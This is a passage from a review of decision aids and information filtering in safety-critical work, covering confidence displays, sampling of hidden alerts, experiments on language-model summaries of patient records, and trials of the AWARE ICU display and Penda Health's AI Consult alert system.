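Stating the aid's confidence has better experimental support. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with an icing aid and 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence in its current advice. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely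 to reverse their first response when it did not work.

An example shows why this can help. Suppose an aid and a pilot would each choose the right response 70% of the time. If the pilot knows only the aid's overall reliability, always following it and always ignoring it both give 70 right responses in 100. If the aid instead correctly reports 90% confidence in 60 cases and 40% in the other 40, the pilot can follow it in the first 60 and get 54 right. If the pilot's own judgement is still right 70% of the time in the other 40, that adds 28, for a total of 82, compared with 70 for either alone.

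A confidence estimate adds very little to read, and it directs checking to the cases that need it most. The pilot in the example does the extra checking in 40 cases instead of 100. But the estimate helps only if it is low when the aid is wrong. A filter that gives an unforeseen danger a low relevance score may also give that score a high confidence estimate. If the filter hides the item, the operator sees neither the item nor the estimate.

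### Sampling what the filter hides

Reviewing a random sample of hidden items can reveal mistakes that the filter does not detect. Conklin and colleagues propose this for a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand nodes. Their system would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and would handle more low-risk alerts automatically when the crew is busy. It would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and periodically require the technician to review a sample.

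Conklin and colleagues recognise that hiding more alerts during busy periods could encourage technicians to approve whatever the system does. They propose forced reviews to keep technicians in the habit of judging alerts for themselves. They have not yet tested whether this works, or whether the submarine data can predict how well someone reviews alerts.

Sampling hidden items is better for measuring a filter's errors than for preventing harm from any one of them. Suppose a filter hides 1,000 alerts a day, of which 2 are important. An operator who reviews 50 of the hidden alerts at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two that day. Over 30 days, the operator would see about 3 of the 60 important alerts. The designers would learn from these that the filter makes mistakes, but the other 57 or so would stay hidden.

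If each alert takes 30 seconds, the daily review takes 25 minutes. Finding half of the important alerts would require reviewing 500 a day, which would take more than four hours. Reviewing mostly alerts that scored just below the filter's threshold could find more of the important ones for the same effort, but it would miss those that scored far below it. The reviewer could also overlook an important alert in the sample, since only one in 500 would matter and people miss rare targets even when they are in full view.

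## Experiments on summaries and answers from language models

A large language model is a program that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text. When it summarises a patient's record, it filters the information, but the summary differs from a decluttered map in two ways.

A language model rewords the information it keeps, so its summary can contain false statements. By contrast, when a system dims distant aircraft, the ones that stay bright are real and in the right place. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covers phone calls in which doctors arranged to move heart-attack patients between hospitals. On several occasions, the model wrote that a patient had received a drug that the referring doctor had only considered or had ready. Researchers usually call a statement with no basis in the source a hallucination.

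The other difference is that a summary has no visible gap where a fact is missing. A dimmed symbol is still on the map, and an operator who has switched off a layer knows which layer it was. A summary that omits a drug allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* why omitted facts are harder to detect than invented ones. A reader can check for invented facts by looking up each statement in the record. To check for omissions, the reader has to read the whole record, decide what matters and compare it with the summary, which is more work than reading the record without a summary.

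### Two designs

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarizes the records of patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, starting from a list of what matters for that disease. These records can contain hundreds or thousands of notes.

A fixed rule first selects the most recent note of each of four types: discharge summary, admission note, outpatient visit and heart ultrasound. A language model, GPT-4o, then extracts whatever each note contains on each item in the list, which includes past heart procedures, how well the heart pumps, and the patient's use of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). The software collects the extracts and labels each with the type and date of its note. Finally, the model turns the extracts into a summary with a section for each item, points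 out where notes disagree and lists the source notes at the end.

The list has the same weakness as goal-directed task analysis, because the summary leaves out any fact that the list's designers didn't think of. The first step also excludes older notes, notes from other hospitals, and laboratory results that nobody copied into a note, so even a perfect model would omit them.

The other design answers questions. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a system that Duke University's hospitals developed. The user types a question or gives Scout a form to fill in. A central language model plans the search and uses other programs to find relevant laboratory results, drugs and passages from notes. It then writes an answer with a citation for each claim. For claims based on notes, an "evidence card" shows the original passage. If a doctor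 asks how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can find when the drug was prescribed and then search for test results from that period.

Scout doesn't need a list for each disease, because the user's question determines what is relevant. But a doctor who doesn't think to ask about an allergy may not learn of it. Citations help readers catch invented or misread facts but not omissions, because a fact missing from the answer has no citation to check.

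### Studies that rate the summary

The simplest way to test a summary is to ask experts to judge it. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of "one-liners", the single sentences in which emergency doctors sum up a patient's history and main complaint. GPT-4o wrote one for each of 99 emergency visits, using notes from the patient's last hospital stay. Twenty-one emergency doctors then compared these with the treating doctors' own one-liners, without knowing which was which.

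On a five-point scale, the model's sentences scored higher than the doctor-written ones for accuracy (4.18 compared with 3.40), completeness (3.69 and 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 and 3.21). Overall, reviewers preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, and had no preference in 11. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's sentence 57% of the time, with a plausible range of 46% to 67%, so the preference could be due to chance.

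The comparison also favoured the model. The treating doctors had examined and talked to their patients, but the reviewers saw only the notes given to the model, so a true detail that a doctor had learned at the bedside could look like a mistake. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the doctor and the model had started from different complaints, and they regard the model's remaining advantage as a likely upper limit. Only one reviewer rated each case, and some reviewers were much stricter than others. The completeness scores are also limited because reviewers couldn't notice that a fact had been omitted if it was missing from their notes too.

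The model's typical errors were about timing. In early tests, it presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as if they came from the current visit. Giving it three examples of doctors' sentences from similar cases reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Doctors made such errors too. In one case, both the doctor's sentence and the model's listed a blood clot in the brain that doctors had initially suspected but that the final scan did not appear to show.

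Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, measured how much doctors edited drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. Ten junior doctors spent 10 minutes reading a patient's record, then had three minutes to edit a draft by a doctor and one by a model, without knowing who had written which. Across 100 admissions, they changed an average of 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors'.

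Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They found that those based on the model's drafts were more complete but contained more made-up statements, so three minutes of editing had not removed every false statement. The model's drafts may have been edited less partly because they were better and partly because their errors were harder to spot.

A Dutch hospital got a different result with whole discharge summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries and found the model's less complete, about equally correct and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's. The total scores were the same because the gain in conciseness offset the loss in completeness, but conciseness doesn't make up for a missing fact that the reader needs.

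Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) also rely only on ratings in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, a study of drone operators who assess casualties after a disaster. Seven people monitored a simulated drone mission for about five minutes with standard displays, and again with a model that interpreted the mission and suggested what to do. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings of mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 with the model, effort from 2.43 to 1.43, and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86.

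The study's few participants found the model pleasant to work with for five minutes and rated their trust in it at 4.64 out of 5. That trust would be good if the model's advice was right, but the study did not measure whether participants made better decisions or noticed mistakes. Practice could also explain some of the fall in workload if they used the standard displays first. Saha and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and advise caution.

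### How often models omit and invent

Several groups have counted errors in medical summaries. Lin and colleagues cite Kahl and colleagues, who evaluated summaries produced inside a hospital record system, and Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, who tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a larger count by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check individual sentences. The last row of the table shows results from a Japanese hospital, reported in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*.

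| Study | Material | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries | 46 in total | 5 in total |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow* | Rehabilitation discharge summaries | 1 in total | 19 in total |

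Omissions were more common than inventions in three of the four studies. The rates look very different partly because the studies counted different things. A rate that seems negligible per sentence can be a serious problem for a whole document. If 1.47% of sentences are inventions and they occur independently, a 20-sentence summary has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the inventions they found could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. By the same standard, 10 of the 19 inventions in the Japanese hospital were major.

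The number of omissions people find also depends on how hard they look. Lin and colleagues built a program to help with the search, which learned from thousands of past hospital stays which note sentences doctors tended to reflect in their own summaries. Given a new stay, the program picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to use, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. Any sentence the summary doesn't cover is a possible omission.

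The researchers tested the program on 25 hospital-course summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two experienced clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 2.8. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. When a language model instead judged which sentences were important, the clinicians confirmed only 3.3 omissions per summary from the same set of summaries. Reviewers without such help may miss many omissions, so the counts in the table could be too low.

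The count of 5.6 omissions may be too low, because the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates per summary and the program would tend to miss facts that doctors habitually leave out of their own summaries. It may also be too high, because the clinicians saw a short explanation of each candidate's context, written by a language model, which may have encouraged them to confirm it. The review included no decoys to show how often they would call an unimportant sentence an omission. The clinicians often disagreed about what was important, so the count also depends on who is judging.

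Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) avoided some of this disagreement in *Synthetic Hospital* by inventing the patients. They built records from medical exam questions, so they had a list of each patient's key findings before the notes were written. They tested ten models, including GPT 5.3 and Opus 4.6. The best model missed roughly half of the relevant findings when summarising a record, and scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 means a summary contains all the key findings and nothing extra.

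But seven doctors who summarised some of the same records averaged only 0.05. The models scored about ten times higher, probably in part because the doctors wrote much shorter summaries. The doctors did about as well as the best models at listing patients' diagnoses. The summary score measures how much of a long list a summary reproduces, and a reader may not need most of that list.

Park and colleagues also compared models given the relevant parts of the record with models that had to search for them, as Scout does. GPT 5.3 scored 0.34 on summaries when it was given the material and 0.14 when it had to search, partly because searches that ended without a usable answer scored zero. When it listed a patient's diagnoses over several visits, searching raised its score from 0.71 to 0.84. A system that is good at finding diagnoses may therefore still write an incomplete summary. The newest models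 in these studies date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

### Experiments that measure what readers do

Readers may not need the facts a summary omits, or may find them elsewhere, so counting omissions doesn't show whether they matter. To test this, Verma and colleagues had eight doctors answer 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients, on matters such as test results, past procedures and drug doses. The doctors had every patient's record, and for half of the patients they also had a summary.

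Doctors answered 86.7% of questions correctly for patients with a summary available, whether or not they used it, and 88.1% for patients without one. They got 88.0% right when they relied on the summary and 86.4% when they used the record, but this comparison is less fair because they chose which to use for each question and may have turned to the record for the harder ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

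Summaries didn't clearly save time either. Doctors took an average of 9.5 minutes with a summary and 10.3 minutes without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Times varied so much that an experiment of this size could have missed a real saving of a minute or two. Doctors who used the summary for more of the questions finished faster, but that may be because they used it more for straightforward patients. Seven of the eight doctors still said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely to use them.

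The doctors were cautious when the summary didn't mention something. They relied on the summary alone for 83% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of questions about reasons not to prescribe a common type of heart drug. If a summary mentions no such reason, either the patient has none or the model omitted it. Verma and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to confirm something they can see than to trust that something unmentioned isn't there.

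This caution is encouraging, given the experiments in which people missed events that an aid failed to announce. But the questionnaire told the doctors what to look for. A doctor admitting a real patient has to think of the question first, and may not do so if the summary never mentions the drug. The questionnaire also covered many of the same facts as the list behind the summaries, so the experiment could provide little evidence about the harm from missing a fact that was on neither.

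Scout produced a much clearer saving. In the trial by Gao and colleagues, 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. A typical task was to fill in a form about a cancer patient for a meeting of specialists. When using Scout, participants were told to check their work. A senior doctor scored the results without knowing which cases had been done with Scout.

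| Measure | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 32.8 | 24.1 |

The time, including time spent typing requests and waiting for answers, fell by 37.6%. Mental demand, effort and time pressure also fell, but frustration didn't clearly change. Participants rated their own performance about 5 points lower with Scout on a 100-point scale, but the senior doctors' scores did not support this. Gao and colleagues suggest that people are more confident in facts they find themselves.

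The senior doctors scored each result from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The researchers wanted to show that Scout did not lower quality, so they used a non-inferiority test and set the largest acceptable loss in advance at half a point. Scout passes if the plausible range for the difference in scores includes no loss of half a point or more.

| Quality score | Average difference with Scout | Plausible range |
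|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

Scout passed on all three, and completeness appears to have improved. Any average loss in accuracy is probably no more than 0.2 points, but the result doesn't show that Scout improved accuracy or that it had no effect.

On the accuracy scale, a score of 8 meant no clinically significant errors, and a 7 meant an error of moderate importance. An average loss of half a point, the limit the researchers set, could therefore mean that half of the results had dropped from 8 to 7. The loss of 0.2 points that the trial could not rule out could mean that one in five had.

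An average can also hide a rare but terrible mistake. Suppose Scout led to one such mistake in 100 cases, which lowered that case's score from 9 to 2, and left the other scores unchanged. The average would fall by only 0.07, so Scout could still pass, even though a hospital might not accept that error rate.

The result applies to people who used Scout and checked its answers, so it doesn't show how accurate Scout is on its own or what would happen if users stopped checking. Only the doctor who had chosen each set of cases scored it. Gao and colleagues had a language model look for errors in the answers, then checked every claim for five patients by hand. The model had flagged 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of those. None of the other six was a complete fabrication; some relied on outdated notes, and two were true but lacked a proper citation.

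This audit checked what Scout had written, and Gao and colleagues leave a fuller study of omissions to future work. The completeness scores are somewhat reassuring about omissions, but they cover only forms with set headings. Neither hospital experiment removed a decisive fact from a summary to test whether doctors would notice. They measured answers and completed forms, which are closer to a decision than ratings are, but did not track patients' outcomes.

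### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three tasks about a simulated factory. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later tasks required combining more information. About half of the managers could question a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the others used a dashboard of charts and tables with the same data. The experiment measured the answers both groups reached.

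| Task | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

Managers using the chatbot were clearly faster only on the easiest task. They were slightly more accurate on the two easier tasks, but accuracy did not differ reliably overall. They also reported a lower workload on all three tasks, though the difference was smaller on the harder ones. On the hardest task, they did no better than managers without the chatbot, and both groups got about half of the answer wrong.

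One likely reason is that a chatbot gives one answer at a time. To compare several machines, a user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back, while a dashboard shows the figures side by side. A chatbot makes a fact easier to find, but the user still has to decide which facts to ask for and how they fit together. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's.

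The tasks always came in the same order, so the dashboard group may have caught up partly because they had learned where everything was. The dashboard also contained only the data and tools that the tasks required. A real dashboard would probably be more cluttered, which might make a chatbot more useful. Of the 234 people who began the main part of the study, 100 dropped out or were excluded, for reasons such as failing attention checks. The remaining managers may have been more careful than most.

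Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that people can ask questions and still see the data behind the answers. This would suit a control room, where an operator could ask why a pressure is falling while the main readings stay in view. The experiment gave each manager only one of the two, so it did not test the combination.

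## Trials and usage records from daily work

In the experiments on language models, researchers timed people as they answered set questions or filled in forms. In daily work, people choose whether to open a tool and what to do with its output, often while other patients are waiting. Researchers have followed two medical systems from development into daily use. One shows intensive-care staff a small part of each patient's record, and the other checks a clinician's notes and interrupts the clinician if something looks wrong.

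### AWARE, a shorter view of the patient's record

AWARE (Ambient Warning and Response Evaluation) is a display that clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in the United States designed for intensive care. The opening screen follows the layout of the unit's beds, with a box for each patient. Coloured icons in each box show how serious the patient's problems are in areas such as the heart, lungs and kidneys. Opening the box brings up the relevant test results, drugs and notes, which AWARE selects using ranks and rules. Clinicians can still use the ordinary electronic record to look up anything AWARE leaves out.

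According to Fierce Healthcare's *Mayo Clinic uses analytics to filter out meaningless data for ICU physicians*, the project began with two years of interviews in which 1,500 clinicians explained which data influenced their decisions. Asking clinicians what they need may not shorten the list of data much. In *Clinical data needs in the neonatal intensive care unit electronic medical record*, Ellsworth, Lang and colleagues (2014) asked 23 clinicians who care for newborns at the Mayo Clinic to rate 98 items from 0 ("not needed") to 6 ("absolutely necessary"). Half of the items averaged 4.5 or higher. Only one item, the QTc value, struck more than a fifth of the clinicians as unnecessary.

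The QTc value measures part of the heartbeat's timing, and some drugs can lengthen it dangerously. It may be useless for most babies but vital for one who has just received such a drug. The survey covered routine decisions, so a filter based on its average ratings would hide the QTc value from everyone. Ratings also differed by role. Supervising doctors gave more very high and very low ratings than the nurse practitioners and junior doctors, who gather data for the morning round and wanted some of every kind of information. Ellsworth and colleagues suggest giving each group its own view.

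The Mayo Clinic first tested AWARE in a 2011 simulation. Twenty intensive-care doctors reviewed the records of patients described as bleeding and answered set questions about them, using AWARE for four patients and the ordinary record for four others.

| Median result | Ordinary record | AWARE |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 58 | 38.8 |
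| Time for the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |

In a simulation, doctors made fewer mistakes when they used AWARE, which removed about 90% of the data. This is some of the clearest evidence that a filter can improve accuracy as well as speed. But as in the test of heart-failure summaries, the doctors were answering set questions, so they knew what to look for. The simulation did not show whether doctors using AWARE would notice a second, unsuspected problem.

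### A trial in working intensive-care units

In 2012, Pickering and colleagues tested AWARE on real morning rounds in four intensive-care units (*The implementation of clinician designed, human-centered electronic medical record viewer*, 2015). They used a step-wedge design, in which all units start with the old system and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. The schedule below is an invented example.

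| Unit | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

A hospital might choose this design because it can train one unit at a time and every unit eventually gets the new system. The design also helps researchers separate the system's effect from other changes. Suppose rounds become faster everywhere in period 3 because fewer patients are arriving. Researchers who only compared units A and B before and after they switched would credit the new display with the improvement. They could discover the mistake by checking units C and D, which would show the same improvement while still using the old display.

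Observers timed how long staff spent gathering data before the round. The median fell from 12 to 9 minutes per patient, based on 80 observations before the switch and 63 after it. For someone with ten patients, this would save half an hour each morning. Staff also found the task easier and less mentally demanding.

These two medians combine all observations from before the switch and all those from after it, so they don't use the main strength of the design. If rounds had become faster over the four months for some other reason, the pattern would be the same. But the result fits the simulation, in which doctors alternated between displays and also worked faster with AWARE. Neither the time saved nor the staff's opinions can show whether decisions on the ward improved, since a display that left out something important would also be quick to read.

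### Whether AWARE helped patients

A study compared patients in four intensive-care units at the Mayo Clinic in 2010, before AWARE was introduced, with patients in the same units in 2014. The share who died in hospital fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2014 patients had much higher severity scores (an average of 62.8, compared with 49.1), so more of them would be expected to die. After a statistical adjustment for severity, the odds of death were 55% lower in 2014. Fierce Healthcare's report that mortality halved is based on this adjusted figure.

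The conclusion therefore depends on whether the 2014 patients really were that much sicker. If staff had just begun to record more of the signs that raise a severity score, the adjustment would have exaggerated AWARE's benefit. Other evidence is mixed. The share of patients on a mechanical ventilator fell from 54% to 40%, which could mean that patients were less sick, but may also reflect that doctors were starting to use masks instead of breathing tubes for some patients.

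Average hospital stays also fell, from 12.1 days to 8.2. The comparison spanned four years and had no control hospital without AWARE, so other changes at the hospital could explain some or all of the drop.

According to CMS's *Health Care Innovation Awards*, the Mayo Clinic received $16 million to develop and test AWARE in four states, with estimated savings of $81 million over three years. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of Hospital-Setting HCIA Awards* (2016), produced for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, gives interim results for this project and nine others. The evaluators measured how much outcomes changed for patients in each project and subtracted the change at similar hospitals over the same period.

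Relative to the comparison group, the share of Mayo patients who returned to hospital within 30 days fell by 2.48 percentage points, but their stays became 1.31 days longer. Stays at the Mayo Clinic may not have actually lengthened, since a fall of 0.7 days there and 2 days elsewhere would give about the same result. The evaluators found no significant change in what Medicare spent on these patients.

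The two analyses covered different patients, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the Medicare result makes it hard to credit AWARE with the whole fall in length of stay between 2010 and 2014. Patients who stay longer may be better prepared to go home, which could explain why fewer returned. The evaluators had only Medicare claims and warn that their comparison groups were imperfect.

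Even a reliable improvement would be difficult to attribute to filtering, because by 2014 AWARE also included checklists, reminders and shared task lists. A reminder to remove an unneeded tube could help a patient whether or not the record was filtered.

Abt Associates reports that clinicians in all ten projects were convinced that their innovation improved care, although most projects had few significant effects on the outcomes the evaluators measured. Most intensive-care doctors at the Mayo Clinic adopted AWARE quickly and said it focused their attention on patients' most urgent needs.

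### Deciding when to interrupt a clinician

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses the other system, AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. They treat everything from fevers to high blood pressure, often without a senior doctor to ask. AI Consult reads their notes and warns them about possible errors. It leaves the whole record on the screen and filters only its own warnings, showing those that it rates as worth an interruption.

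*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its clinical decision support tool. An early version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. A system that gives advice only on request also can't help someone who doesn't realise they are making a mistake.

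In the later version, whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or drugs, the software automatically sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
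| Red | A likely or serious danger to the patient | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw no message kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

Penda set the threshold for each colour mainly by giving the model examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, always justify a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's medical history also produced red alerts. These were reasonable, but so frequent that clinicians might have started to ignore all alerts, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Penda made the rule more lenient, accepting that alerts would no longer interrupt clinicians about some of these gaps.

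The timing of alerts was just as difficult. Penda first planned to check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. One test version checked earlier, but it counted closing a red alert as finishing a section, so it checked a half-written note and produced another alert.

Some problems appeared only in real clinics. When many clinicians used the system at once, it responded so slowly that its advice arrived too late. Penda's staff found this by watching people work, and engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so no alert could reach them in time. Penda had to persuade them to change how they worked.

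### Alerts that changed nothing

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and recording the result without showing it. Penda could then see which alerts these clinicians would have received and whether they fixed the problems without help.

Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the notes was still red when last checked. At first, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Clinicians who saw the alerts resolved hardly any more problems than those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them good, so poor advice did not seem to be the main reason.

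Penda then made the system faster, appointed an enthusiastic clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told clinicians how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The display had changed little, so much of its effect came from managers persuading clinicians to use it.

The alert rate could fall even if care did not improve, because clinicians who know that their manager is watching the alert colour could edit a note until the alert disappears without changing the treatment. Korom and colleagues therefore had 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rate the notes from 5,666 visits. The main comparison began after clinicians had a month to get used to the system.

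| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The later improvement supports Penda's view that the coaching mattered. Clinicians with AI Consult also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which a first check gave a red result fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%.

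The doctors judged clinicians' notes, which may differ from what the clinicians did. A clinician who always asks about allergies but records the answer only after an alert would appear to have improved. The ratings were also fairly subjective, as two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

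The same ratings show how often AI Consult missed a problem. The table gives the share of visits in which doctors found an error, grouped by the colour of the last check.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours helped separate better decisions from worse ones for diagnosis and treatment, but gave no useful information for tests. Doctors still found an error in about a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments marked green. Some of these errors may be disagreements between doctors, and some may have been impossible to detect from the notes.

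The tick could also discourage clinicians from checking their own work, as the aid in Skitka's flying task did. But total errors fell in the study, so if the tick did make some clinicians careless, the alerts prevented more errors on average than the carelessness caused.

### The Penda Health trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of whether patients recovered better when their clinicians had AI Consult. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers again randomised clinicians rather than individual patients, because a clinician who learned something from an alert could use it with the next patient.

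The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a dangerous prescription. Researchers called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult raised or lowered the odds of failure.

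The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted figures favour AI Consult. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The invented figures below show how an uneven spread can reverse a result.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
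|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined results because most of the patients it was used for were at the clinic with more failures.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that reduces treatment errors by about 13%. If AI Consult prevented one failure in ten, it would have prevented about 9 in this trial, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14 between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

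Many common illnesses also get better on their own, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may make only a small difference to patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult. But clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's writing. Measures that depended less on wording changed little. Clinicians with AI Consult were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or at identifying high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient,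 while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28% of cases.

Students in the flying experiment followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong prompts, whereas Penda's clinicians more often failed to act fully on good advice. One explanation is that following a prompt in the experiment took one button press, while following an alert could mean questioning a patient again or ordering another test. Clinicians may also have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for the test.

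The trial did not repeat the incentives that Penda had used earlier in the year, which may be one reason so much advice went unused. It also began only four days after the earlier study ended, in the same group of clinics. Some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would make the two groups more alike.

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. A newer model might catch more of the errors that got a green tick, but clinicians would not necessarily act on better advice.

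### Rare cases and routine logs

The failure rate can hide a patient for whom an alert mattered a great deal, because one case among thousands would hardly affect it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping, and says that on any other day the problem would have gone unnoticed and the child "would have just gone home". This single case cannot prove that AI Consult made the difference, because nobody can know what Njeri would have done without it.

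Rare harms are just as hard to measure. In the control group, 17 patients died or were hospitalized, compared with 14 in the AI Consult group. Reviewers did not blame AI Consult for any of these cases, but there were too few to show that it is safe. The panel that reviewed alerts also couldn't detect dangers that AI Consult had failed to flag.

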